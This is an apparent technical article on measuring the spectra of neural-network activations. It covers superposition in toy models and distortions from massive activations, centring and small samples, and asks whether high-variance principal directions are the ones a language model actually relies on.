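Without the ReLU, the best solution keeps only as many features as there are dimensions, much as PCA would, because adding more would cause more error from interference than it removed. The ReLU reduces this error by removing negative interference. In a pentagon of unit vectors, neighbouring features have an inner product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and non-neighbouring features have cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If the first feature is active alone with strength 1, then Wᵀx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The ReLU sets both negative entries to zero, and a negative b can reduce the two false signals of 0.31.

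This works badly when features occur together. If the first and third are both active, Wᵀx is (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5), so the absent second feature looks more than three times as strong as either of the two present features. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features rarely occur together. When each feature was absent only 80% of the time, the five-feature network from the first section stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors and dropped the fifth, instead of arranging all five in a pentagon.

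To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j(W_i·W_j)²

The sum includes j = i, so a feature perpendicular to all others has D_i = 1. Each member of an opposite pair of equal length has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² ≈ 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension and all five together use exactly two. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at such fractions, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat geometry is at least partly specific to toy models.

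These experiments also showed where PCA is appropriate. When two features always occurred together and the network had room for only one vector, it stored their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and ignored the difference. As the features became less sparse, the solution approached PCA. In larger toy networks, features that occurred together tended to have nearly perpendicular vectors, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. PCA might therefore work on a narrow set of inputs where few other features are active, which may partly explain why it worked so well on the nuclear network. But it is little help in explaining a language model's behaviour on all kinds of text.

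### From feature vectors to the spectrum of activations

The toy model makes it possible to calculate what the spectrum of activations depends on. Let x = Wf, where x is one activation vector written as a column, and let f have mean m. The mean of x is Wm, so

Cov(x) = E[(Wf − Wm)(Wf − Wm)ᵀ] = W E[(f − m)(f − m)ᵀ] Wᵀ = W Cov(f) Wᵀ

The spectrum of activations thus combines the geometry of the feature vectors, in W, with the statistics of the features, in Cov(f). If the features are uncorrelated and feature i has variance s_i, the formula becomes Σ s_iW_iW_iᵀ. If all the variances also equal the same number s, it becomes

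Cov(x) = sWWᵀ

The matrix WWᵀ is called the frame operator. The spectrum of activations matches its spectrum up to a constant only in special cases like this one. The polygon is another such case. Its features are negatively correlated because only one can be active at a time, but their vectors sum to zero, which cancels out the correlations.

Even in these special cases, the spectrum doesn't determine which features share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues, who call D_i the capacity of a feature, proved that the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. They also proved that a matrix W with equal singular values can divide the full capacity among features in any way, as long as no feature gets more than one dimension. For example, there are at least two ways to place three features in a plane so that WWᵀ is the identity:

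| Arrangement | Feature vectors | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|
| One feature alone, two opposite | (1, 0), (0, 0.71), (0, −0.71) | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Triangle | (0.82, 0), (−0.41, 0.71), (−0.41, −0.71) | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |

In the first arrangement, one feature has its own dimension and is free of interference, while in the second, every feature interferes with the other two. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the activations have the same flat spectrum in both arrangements.

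### When the feature vectors are known

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest reply to this view. It agrees that a global spectrum can hide how individual features share space, but argues that spectral methods reveal a great deal about geometry once the feature vectors are available, and that this geometry can be meaningful. Two unrelated features may overlap just to save space, while the days of the week may share a plane because their order matters. A list of feature directions alone does not distinguish these cases.

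Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis:

```
      rock   paper  scissors  heads  tails
W = [ 1/2    1/2      −1        0      0  ]
    [ √3/2  −√3/2      0        0      0  ]
    [ 0      0         0        1     −1  ]
```

The frame operator WWᵀ is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 3/2, 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2 and 1 + 1 = 2. These are its eigenvalues.

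These numbers are the features per dimension: three hand signs share two dimensions, which gives 3/2, and two sides of a coin share one, which gives 2. The reciprocals are the dimensions per feature, 2/3 for each hand sign and 1/2 for each side of the coin. The definition of D_i gives the same fractions, since the sum of squared inner products is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 for rock and 1 + 1 = 2 for heads. The eigenspaces also separate the two games, because features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular and can't interfere.

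The same approach gives a short proof of the limit on total capacity. Write F for WWᵀ and suppose that it is invertible. The sum in the definition of D_i equals W_iᵀFW_i, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖W_i‖⁴ ≤ (W_iᵀFW_i)(W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i)

Dividing by W_iᵀFW_i shows that D_i is at most W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i. These upper bounds add up to the trace of F⁻¹F, which is the number of dimensions. The D_i can add up to that number only if every nonzero W_i is an eigenvector of F. For each nonzero W_i, D_i is then ‖W_i‖²/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue of W_i.

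Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. Across the whole range, the features' dimensionalities added up to nearly the network's full width, so each feature lay almost entirely in a single eigenspace. The largest deviations came from a few features in networks with very sparse inputs.

Even in this setting, eigenvalues do not always identify how the feature vectors are arranged. Eight unit vectors at the corners of a cube have the same eigenvalue, 8/3, as eight at the corners of a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish such shapes by examining the eigenspaces of WᵀW, the matrix of inner products between feature vectors. Tied eigenvalues are a problem here too, because two unrelated triangles in perpendicular planes would share the eigenvalue 3/2, and the frame operator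 alone would not separate them.

The larger limitation is that the method starts from W, whose columns are the feature vectors by design in a toy network. Nobody has such a matrix for a language model, and the spectrum of activations is a poor substitute. Suppose every input contains one randomly chosen hand sign, and some inputs also contain a fair coin toss. Changing how often the coin appears changes the variances of the activations, even though the feature vectors stay fixed.

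| Inputs with a coin toss | Variances in the hand-sign plane | Variance along the coin axis |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| half | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| one in ten | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 |

None of these rows reproduces the 3-to-4 ratio of the frame operator's eigenvalues. When half the inputs contain a toss, all three variances are equal, so PCA may return directions that mix the two games. When tosses are rarer still, the coin's axis has the lowest variance, although its geometry hasn't changed. A later section covers whether such low-variance directions matter to a network.

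### What sparse dictionaries use instead

Better measurement of the covariance matrix wouldn't recover W. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. For any orthogonal matrix R with one row and column per feature,

(WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

so the columns of WR explain the covariance matrix as well as the true feature vectors do. If the features are independent and Gaussian, nothing else in the data can help, because a Gaussian distribution is completely determined by its mean and covariance.

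Other distributions contain more information. In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2024) study when the distribution of x = Wf determines W, apart from the order and scale of its columns, assuming the features are independent. W cannot be recovered if two or more features are Gaussian. If none are, an earlier theorem that they build on guarantees recovery whenever no two columns lie on the same line, even if there are more features than dimensions. Heads and tails fail this condition because their vectors are opposites, so the analysis could merge them into a single feature with positive and negative values. A dictionary that allows only positive strengths can keep them apart.

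Practical methods have tighter limits than this theorem. The method in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) recovers the matrices W_iW_iᵀ and requires them to be linearly independent, so it can recover at most d(d + 1)/2 features from a layer with d dimensions, or 500,500 when d is 1,000.

Sparsity is one way for a feature to be non-Gaussian, and a calculation by Scherlis and colleagues shows why it doesn't show up in the covariance matrix. Suppose a feature is present with probability p, and its strength when present has mean 0 and variance 1/p. Its overall variance is then p × 1/p = 1, however rare it is, but its average fourth power is K/p, where K is the kurtosis of the strength when present (its average fourth power divided by its squared variance). If the strength is spread evenly over an interval centered on 0, K is 9/5. The covariance matrix is then the same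 for a feature that is always present, one that is present 1% of the time, and a Gaussian with the same variance, but their average fourth powers are 1.8, 180 and 3.

The same fourth moment also affects whether superposition occurs. In a toy network with a squared activation function, Scherlis and colleagues found that features share dimensions only if it exceeds 3. If the features' strengths are evenly spread, they must be absent more than 40% of the time to meet this condition. Sparsity thus makes superposition worthwhile and also produces a statistical pattern that researchers can use to separate the features.

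Sparse dictionary methods look for that trace by describing each activation vector with as few active entries as possible. Suppose two features have perpendicular unit vectors and only one is active at a time. Along the true directions, the coefficients are (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both coefficients have an absolute value of about 0.71. The squares add up to 1 in both cases, so a criterion based on squared size cannot distinguish the two sets of directions. The absolute values add up to 1 for the true directions and about 1.41 for the rotated ones, so a penalty on absolute values is lower for the true directions. Many sparse autoencoders use such a penalty, and others limit the number of active entries directly.

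Sparsity also helps identify which features are active. When there are more features than dimensions, many different lists f produce the same x, so knowing W is not enough to tell which features are active. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing signals from few measurements, show that f can often be recovered if most of its entries are zero.

The theorems don't guarantee that a trained dictionary finds the network's own features, because they assume independent features and unlimited data, while real features are often correlated and some are extremely rare. Anthropic has suggested that most of a large model's features may be too rare for current dictionary methods to detect.

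## What distorts a measured spectrum

The constructions in the previous section take the covariance matrix as given. In practice, researchers estimate it from a limited number of tokens, and one or two tokens can have activations so large that they determine most of the estimate. A concentrated spectrum may then reflect those tokens and show almost nothing about the others.

### One token can dominate a layer

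In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream grow to hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes the usual definition of these massive activations, which is an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

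Massive activations usually occur at the first token of a text and are closely tied to attention. The weights that an attention head gives to the available tokens must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is useful to the head. In that case, much of the weight goes to the first token, which researchers therefore call an attention sink. This token's vector contains little or no information about the text. In models that generate text, a token's activation vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a special start token has the same vector in every text.

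Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a token forces the spectrum to be concentrated. Let x₀ be the row of X that belongs to the extreme token, and let M = ‖x₀‖². Let R be the sum of the squared norms of all the other rows, and θᵢ the angle between xᵢ and x₀. Define

α = (1/R) Σ_{i≠0} ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ

This α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the other tokens align with the extreme one. It is unrelated to the power-law exponent α of earlier sections.

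The proof projects every row onto the direction of the extreme token, v = x₀/‖x₀‖. Since σ₁² is the largest value that ‖Xv‖² can take for any unit vector v, this particular choice gives a lower bound:

σ₁² ≥ ‖Xv‖² = Σᵢ (xᵢ·v)² = M + Σ_{i≠0} ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ = M + αR

The squared singular values add up to M + R, so the first direction holds at least (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total energy.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, one with norm 1,000 and the rest with norm 10. Then M = 1,000,000 and R = 999 × 100 = 99,900. Even if α is zero, the first direction holds at least 90.9% of the energy. This is true even if the other 999 tokens are all perpendicular to one another and so use as many directions as possible. In that case, the stable rank is 1.1, the participation ratio is 1.2, and the entropy of the squared singular values gives an effective rank of 2.5. Without the extreme token, all three would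 be 999.

Real models behave similarly. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked six models, with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, through all their layers on a set of mathematics problems. They decomposed the activations for each prompt separately, without centring. The norm of the first token jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers, and the entropy of the spectrum fell at the same point. Layer-to-layer changes in the norm and the entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the lower bound nearly equalled the measured σ₁². The term αR was small compared with M, so the concentration came from the size of one token and not from the other tokens pointing the same way.

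The size of the extreme token also depends on training settings such as weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero. In training runs by McClendon and colleagues, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Four times as much weight decay would therefore about halve the peak. In the example, halving the large token's norm lowers the guaranteed share of the first direction from 91% to 71%, even though the other 999 tokens haven't changed.

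### Whether the compression has a function

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then removed the massive activation to test its effect on the spectrum. In LLaMA3 8B, the feed-forward part of the first layer produces it, so they set that part's output to zero for the first token only. The token then stayed within twice the size of the others, no attention sink formed, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in several stages, and they had to remove every stage to eliminate the concentration in the spectrum.

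It is unclear how spread out the spectrum was after this ablation, because the paper gives the entropy as 0.5 bits but also calls the measure "normalized entropy". If the value is in bits, the effective rank was 2^0.5, or about 1.4, so something other than the massive activation was still concentrating the spectrum. This may have been a mean shared by all the tokens, since the matrix was not centred. If the value was instead divided by the largest possible entropy, it corresponds to an effective rank of 10 for a prompt of 100 tokens, and the massive activation was what had kept the spectrum close to rank one.

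Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues treat the concentration as part of how the model processes text. In their account, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it to predict the next token. The massive activation marks the start of compression. A head that attends to the first token receives almost nothing from it, so the attention sink lets heads leave the other tokens nearly unchanged. This limits further mixing, which could otherwise make the tokens too similar.

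They also tested each layer's activations on 32 embedding tasks, such as grouping or retrieving similar texts. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the models, where it was 10–20% better than in early or late layers. Next-token prediction kept improving until the last layer. They concluded that embedding tasks benefit from compression, while generating text needs the later expansion.

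The first token's extreme vector can by itself make the spectrum look concentrated, even if the other tokens' vectors are spread out. The attention sink may well be useful, but neither its usefulness nor good performance on embedding tasks at the same depth shows whether the middle layers compress what they represent about the text. To test for compression, one has to measure the spectrum without letting the first token dominate it.

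### Scaling every token to the same size

Wang did this for Qwen3-0.6B by dividing each token's vector by its root mean square, so that all tokens had the same norm. Wang used the unmodified pretrained model, which has 28 layers and 1,024 coordinates per layer.

| Layer | Tokens | Largest direction's share of variance | Covariance effective rank | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | unscaled | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 |
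| 14 | scaled | 5.8% | 309 | 718 |
| last | unscaled | 13.4% | 193 | 771 |
| last | scaled | 13.1% | 192 | 765 |

Before scaling, layer 14 appears to have collapsed almost completely, although nothing is wrong with the model. Its covariance effective rank is so close to the minimum of 1 that it could hardly fall further, whatever happened to the other tokens. Wang concludes that any reported changes in this statistic for such a layer are artifacts if the tokens weren't scaled. Scaling makes almost no difference in the last layer, where Wang took the vectors after the model's final normalisation.

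Outliers affect RankMe less because it uses singular values instead of their squares. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the first direction accounts for 91% of the sum of the squared singular values but only 9% of the sum of the singular values. The entropy of the singular values therefore gives an effective rank of 723, compared with 2.5 for their squares. RankMe still rose sixfold when Wang scaled the tokens.

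Scaling also reversed the order of the two layers by covariance effective rank. The middle layer was far more concentrated than the last layer before scaling and less concentrated afterwards. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* reports a similar pattern in Llama 3, where the participation ratio rose towards the middle layers and then fell. That analysis used only the last token of each sentence, which leaves out the start token. These are only two models, and Wang measured only two layers, but they suggest that the middle layers may represent ordinary tokens in more dimensions than the last layers do. If so, the compression that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured does not describe the representation of the text.

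One argument for scaling is that most current transformers do something similar, normalising each token's vector before a layer processes it. As McClendon and colleagues point out, the layer's computation therefore depends much more on the vector's direction than on its length. But scaling also erases differences in length between ordinary tokens, which may matter for some questions.

Centring removes little of an extreme token's energy. In the 1,000-token example, if the other tokens are perpendicular to the extreme token, the average projection onto its direction is 1. Subtracting this average removes 1,000 × 1² = 1,000 from an energy of 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Centring also removes little when many texts are pooled. Wang used 256 sequences with about 31,000 tokens in total. If the first token of each sequence had the same extreme vector, those tokens would make up 0.8% of the rows, and centring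 would remove 0.8% of the energy along their direction. In layer 14, centring raised RankMe from 120 to 121.

### How centring can reverse a trend

Centring can affect the measured spectrum even after scaling has dealt with the extreme tokens, because ordinary tokens also have a non-zero mean. If the mean and the shape of the cloud of activations both change during training, the centred and uncentred spectra can move in opposite directions.

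For example, suppose the toy layer from the first section has mean (10, 0) at one checkpoint. By the next, the mean has shrunk to (2, 0) and the variance along the weaker direction has halved. The centred Gram matrix changes from diag(18, 2) to diag(18, 1), while the uncentred one changes from diag(418, 2) to diag(34, 1).

| RankMe without ε | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Centred | 1.75 | 1.63 |
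| Uncentred | 1.27 | 1.52 |

The cloud has become more concentrated, as the centred version correctly indicates. The uncentred version rises because the mean no longer dominates.

The same disagreement appeared in the three runs where Wang set the learning rate too high. Centred RankMe fell by 4.7, 6.7 and 16.4, while the original version rose by 14.4 and 10.5 in the first two runs and fell by 1.5 in the third.

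A shrinking mean is a plausible explanation here too. When all tokens have the same length, the average cosine similarity between them is almost exactly the mean's share of the total energy. The similarity was 0.39 at the end of Wang's ordinary training runs, so the mean held about that share of the energy in the uncentred matrix. The excessive learning rate lowered the similarity, which would raise the uncentred RankMe even if the cloud around the mean were contracting.

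### Too few samples

A small sample also makes a spectrum look more concentrated than it is. The number of tokens limits the rank, as the first section explained, but the bias remains even when there are at least as many tokens as coordinates.

The participation ratio shows why, because it can be calculated from the entries of a matrix without finding the eigenvalues. For data with a mean of zero, the entries of XXᵀ give

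PR = (average of ‖xᵢ‖²)² / (average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all pairs i, j)

Suppose each of n inputs has d independent Gaussian coordinates with a variance of 1. The true participation ratio is d, because every direction has the same variance. The squared norm of a row is about d, so the numerator is about d². For two different inputs, the squared inner product is d on average. But a fraction 1/n of the pairs match an input with itself, and for these pairs the squared inner product is ‖xᵢ‖⁴, or about d². The denominator is therefore about d + d²/n, and

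measured PR ≈ d²/(d + d²/n) = nd/(n + d)

| Inputs, in a layer with 1,000 dimensions | Measured participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 909 |
| 100,000 | 990 |

With 1,000 inputs, the measured eigenvalues range from almost 0 to about 4, although the true ones all equal 1. The limited sample alone produces this clear decline from the strongest direction to the weakest.

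*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives a more general approximation. For n inputs and m neurons sampled from a very large population whose true participation ratio is γ,

1/(measured PR) ≈ 1/n + 1/m + 1/γ

This assumes that all three numbers are large, that the inputs have similar overall response sizes, and that the neurons do too. Researchers who study an artificial network can usually record every neuron, so they need to correct only for the limited number of inputs. If unlimited inputs would give the value D, then n inputs give a measured value of about nD/(n + D).

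The bias is largest for the most spread-out layers, so it makes layers look more alike than they are. If one layer has D = 34, the value for a 1/i spectrum with 1,000 dimensions, and another has D = 1,000, the true ratio is about 29. With 50 inputs, the measured values would be about 20 and 48, a ratio of only 2.4.

The paper corrects the bias by leaving out the terms that cause it. In the Gaussian example, dropping the pairs that match an input with itself reduces the denominator to d, and the ratio becomes d²/d = d. For centred activations, the corrected estimator must also average products over three or four different inputs, so it needs at least four inputs. The same method applies to neurons when a recording covers only some of them. The corrected numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias.

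In a test on synthetic data with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. For 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the approximation above implies that the usual estimate would be only about 29. The paper then applied both estimators to smaller and smaller subsets of recordings from mice, macaques and humans, and the corrected estimate changed less. Nobody knows the true dimensionality of these recordings, so the test shows that the corrected estimator is stable but can't confirm that it is right.

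The final test used Llama 3 activations for the same 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate of dimensionality was much too low in every layer. It still showed the overall pattern across layers, but the corrected estimate revealed finer differences between them. A small sample may therefore be enough to show which layers have higher dimensionality, even if the estimates are too low.

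This correction applies only to the participation ratio. The entropy-based ranks and the power-law exponent have their own biases. The correction also assumes independent samples, but tokens from the same text tend to be related, so 31,000 tokens from 256 sequences provide less information than 31,000 tokens from separate texts. It also doesn't reduce the effect of massive activations, which would dominate the spectrum even with unlimited data.

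Comparing two halves of a dataset checks the directions as well as the eigenvalues. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, applied this check to gradients, which measure how the model's loss responds to small changes in the activations. In several models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the top 128 directions held over 99% of the energy in a sample of 200 gradients. The small sample guarantees some of this concentration, because 200 gradients give at most 200 non-zero eigenvalues, so the top 128 must hold at least 64% of the energy. Comparing halves showed that the subspace spanned by the top directions was not stable at this sample size.

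### Nearly rank one or nearly full rank

These distortions explain how two careful studies reached opposite conclusions about almost the same model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the middle layers of LLaMA3 8B are close to rank one. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, reported that the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has an effective rank of about 90% of its 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 3,700. (The outputs of the attention layers, which a later section covers, came to about 60%.) They made different choices at almost every step:

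| Choice | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | tokens of one prompt | 10 million tokens from many texts |
| Centred | no | yes |
| Extreme tokens | included | excluded if the norm is over five standard deviations from the mean |
| Entropy computed from | σᵢ² | σᵢ |
| Result in the middle of the network | close to one direction | about 3,700 directions |

Several of these choices could account for much of the gap. The effective rank of activations from a 150-token prompt can't exceed 150, which is under 4% of 4,096. Using σᵢ instead of σᵢ² raises the effective rank of a 1/i spectrum with 1,000 dimensions from 180 to 787. Excluding the extreme token in the earlier example raises the effective rank from 2.5 to 999. Wang and colleagues describe their outliers as extremely rare, but one token in a thousand is enough to cause this difference.

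Both results are correct. The first describes all the tokens of a single prompt, including one with an enormous activation, while the second describes ordinary tokens from many texts and uses a statistic that gives weak directions a lot of weight. For example, Wang and colleagues found that every singular value of the residual stream was more than 1% of the largest, but a direction whose singular value is 1% of the largest has only a ten-thousandth of the top direction's variance.

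*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used a third choice of rows, the tokens of selected words in complete sentences, and counted the principal directions needed to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count dropped sharply in the middle layers and recovered near the end. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, it fell gradually. The sharp drop coincided with outlier activations. The largest activation was about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only about 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

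Li and Subramani's result for Llama is compatible with that of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who found a token with extremely large activations in that model. That token was the special start token, which Li and Subramani did not select because it is not a word. Qwen2.5 doesn't normally add a start token, so the first word of a sentence may take on the extreme values instead. The apparent difference in geometry between the two models could then come partly from how they mark the beginning of a text. Linear classifiers could still identify grammatical features such as tense with high accuracy in the collapsed layers, so the collapse had not removed this information.

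### What a reported spectrum must specify

Engineers who want to store activations with fewer bits need to include extreme tokens, because the largest values determine the range the number format must cover. Researchers who want to know how a layer represents text should exclude them or scale every token. They also need to look for extreme tokens in each model separately, because McClendon and colleagues found that the position can vary between training runs and isn't always the first token. Three versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in random seed had none of their three most extreme coordinates in common.

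To make a spectrum interpretable and comparable with others, a paper should state:

- The model, the layer and the exact place in the layer, including whether the vectors come from before or after normalisation.
- What the rows are: all the tokens of one prompt, tokens pooled from many texts, last tokens or averages. If the model adds a start token, the paper should say whether the matrix includes it.
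- The number of rows and of separate texts, the width of the layer, and how much the result changes with half the data.
- Whether the authors centred the data, and whether they subtracted one mean for each text or a single mean for the whole dataset.
- Whether they scaled the tokens or removed outliers, with the threshold they used and the number of tokens removed.
- Whether the statistic uses singular values or their squares and, for an entropy, whether it is in bits or nats (units based on the natural logarithm) or is a fraction of the maximum.
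- The share of the largest direction, with and without the most extreme tokens.

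## Whether high-variance directions matter most to the network

A spectrum ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, but even a carefully measured spectrum doesn't guarantee that the network uses the highest-variance directions most. Anyone who keeps only the leading principal directions is assuming that it does.

A simple case shows what the spectrum leaves out. Suppose the next step in the network is a weighted sum w·x of the activations, and let wᵢ be the component of w along the i-th principal direction. Coordinates along different principal directions are uncorrelated, so

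Var(w·x) = Σ λᵢwᵢ²

Each direction contributes its variance multiplied by its squared weight. The toy layer from the first section has variances of 6 and 0.67, so with weights of 1 and 3, both directions contribute 6. With weights of 1 and 5, the lower-variance direction contributes almost three times as much as the other. The weights are in the rest of the network, so they don't appear in the spectrum of the activations. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) expresses the same idea as importance = variance × sensitivity, where sensitivity is how strongly the output responds to a small change along a direction.

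### Two features that a network computes equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested the assumption on networks whose correct computation they knew in advance. They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to equal the value of a single input, an easy feature to compute. The other had to indicate whether the sum of four different inputs was odd, a much harder one. The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant. After training, the network computed both features perfectly on new lists.

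They then examined the layer just before the outputs, where both features have the same role because a single weighted sum turns each one into an answer. They measured each feature's share of the variance by predicting the activations from the feature's value. According to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

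A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, but the hard feature was barely visible. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one until they kept at least four. Dropping the top components instead hurt performance on the easy feature more.

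The hard feature had little variance, but the network still relied on its direction. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the typical activations with and without a feature, and added multiples of it to the network's activations or subtracted them. They could flip the network's answer about either feature for every input without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature required a smaller change. This fits the formula above, because the hard feature's activations for the two answers lie closer together and the network is more sensitive to differences between them.

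Low variance isn't a sign of importance either. The final layer computes only two numbers, so at most two dimensions of the layer before it can affect the output, and the rest are irrelevant, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. A method that ignored variance would therefore weight noise as heavily as signal.

### Why the easy feature gets more variance

One cause is the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed, although the easy feature still had more.

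The other cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that aren't equivalent. Take the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs X and Y, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A layer could compute it from two intermediate units in either of these ways:

| X, Y | XOR | Code A: (X or Y, X and Y) | Code B: (X and not Y, Y and not X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
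| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

XOR equals the first unit minus the second in code A, and the sum of the two units in code B. But code A gives the same activations to the two inputs for which XOR is 1, while code B does so for the two inputs for which XOR is 0, so no transformation can turn one code into the other.

Both codes also vary in ways that XOR doesn't explain. If the four inputs are equally common, the total variance of code A is 0.375. The average vector is (1, 0) when XOR is 1 and (0.5, 0.5) when it is 0, and the difference between these accounts for 0.125 of the total. XOR therefore explains only a third of the variance in code A, even though the two units exist solely to compute XOR. The share is the same in code B. By contrast, a single input explains all the variance of a unit that copies it.

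To allow for such codes, Lampinen and colleagues also measured how much variance any pattern of the four relevant inputs could explain. The gap remained with this change alone but disappeared when they also trained the hard feature first, so the two causes together account for it.

The variance a feature explains also depends on how common the feature is. Features present in 10% of the lists explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the network learning common features earlier, but part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. A feature that is present with probability p and shifts the activations by a distance D adds a variance of p(1 − p)D². For the same D, the rarer feature has 0.09/0.25, or 36%, of the variance of the common one. A feature present in one input out of 10,000 would have only 0.04%, however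 much the network relied on it when it appeared.

The bias towards easy features was common but not universal. Image networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, represented an object's shape more strongly than its color, although color was easier to learn. Some networks trained with dropout ended up representing the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. So a standard correction for difficulty can't recover a feature's importance from its variance.

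In principle, how much variance a direction explains can be unrelated to how much the network uses it. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating with the original numbers. Every step depends on the original numbers, yet they explain essentially none of the variance in the encrypted ones. If they explained a noticeable share, an attacker could use that to guess them. These calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar constraints may lead trained networks to use simpler representations.

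### Necessary and sufficient directions

Researchers can test the importance of directions by deleting some of them and running the rest of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that there are two different questions to ask about any part of a network. It is necessary if the behavior fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behavior without the other parts under test. For a group of top directions T and the remaining directions R, the simplest possibilities are:

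| What the behavior requires | Remove T | Keep only T |
|---|---|---|
| both T and R | fails | fails |
| either T or R | works | works |
| T | fails | works |
| R | works | fails |

Li and colleagues ran both tests on six language models, using multiple-choice science questions from the SciQ dataset. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 0.25. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models.

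| Principal directions | OLMo-2-7B | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.970 | 0.838 |
| all except the top 10 | 0.966 | 0.849 |
| all except the top 50 | 0.970 | 0.835 |
| only the top 10 | 0.155 | 0.225 |
| only the top 50 | 0.308 | 0.318 |

The directions with the most variance were neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. Removing them changed accuracy by at most 0.011 in each of the six models, and keeping only the top 50 left every model just above chance.

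The models did equally well without the top 50 directions, so the results don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that language understanding requires the whole spectrum. The tests show that the models need something outside the top 50, but not how much of it. The task may also be unable to detect what the top directions do. A direction that raised the scores of all four options equally wouldn't change which one the model chose, but it could matter a great deal when the model writes freely.

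The results also don't prove that the intact model ignores its top directions when it answers these questions. Suppose the behavior requires (A or B) and C, where A is among the top directions and B and C are not. Removing the top directions does no harm because B replaces A, and keeping only the top directions fails because C is missing. These results match the last row of the table of possibilities, even though the intact model may use A every time. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real cases in which some attention heads take over when a researcher disables others. The backup heads usually restore only part of the lost effect, about 70% in one study, so a sensitive measure can often still detect the loss.

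### How many directions a language model needs

Instead of testing a fixed number of directions, one can add them in order of variance until the model works again. Wang and colleagues did this in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced one kind of activation with its projection onto the first n singular directions, and measured

fraction recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with n directions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

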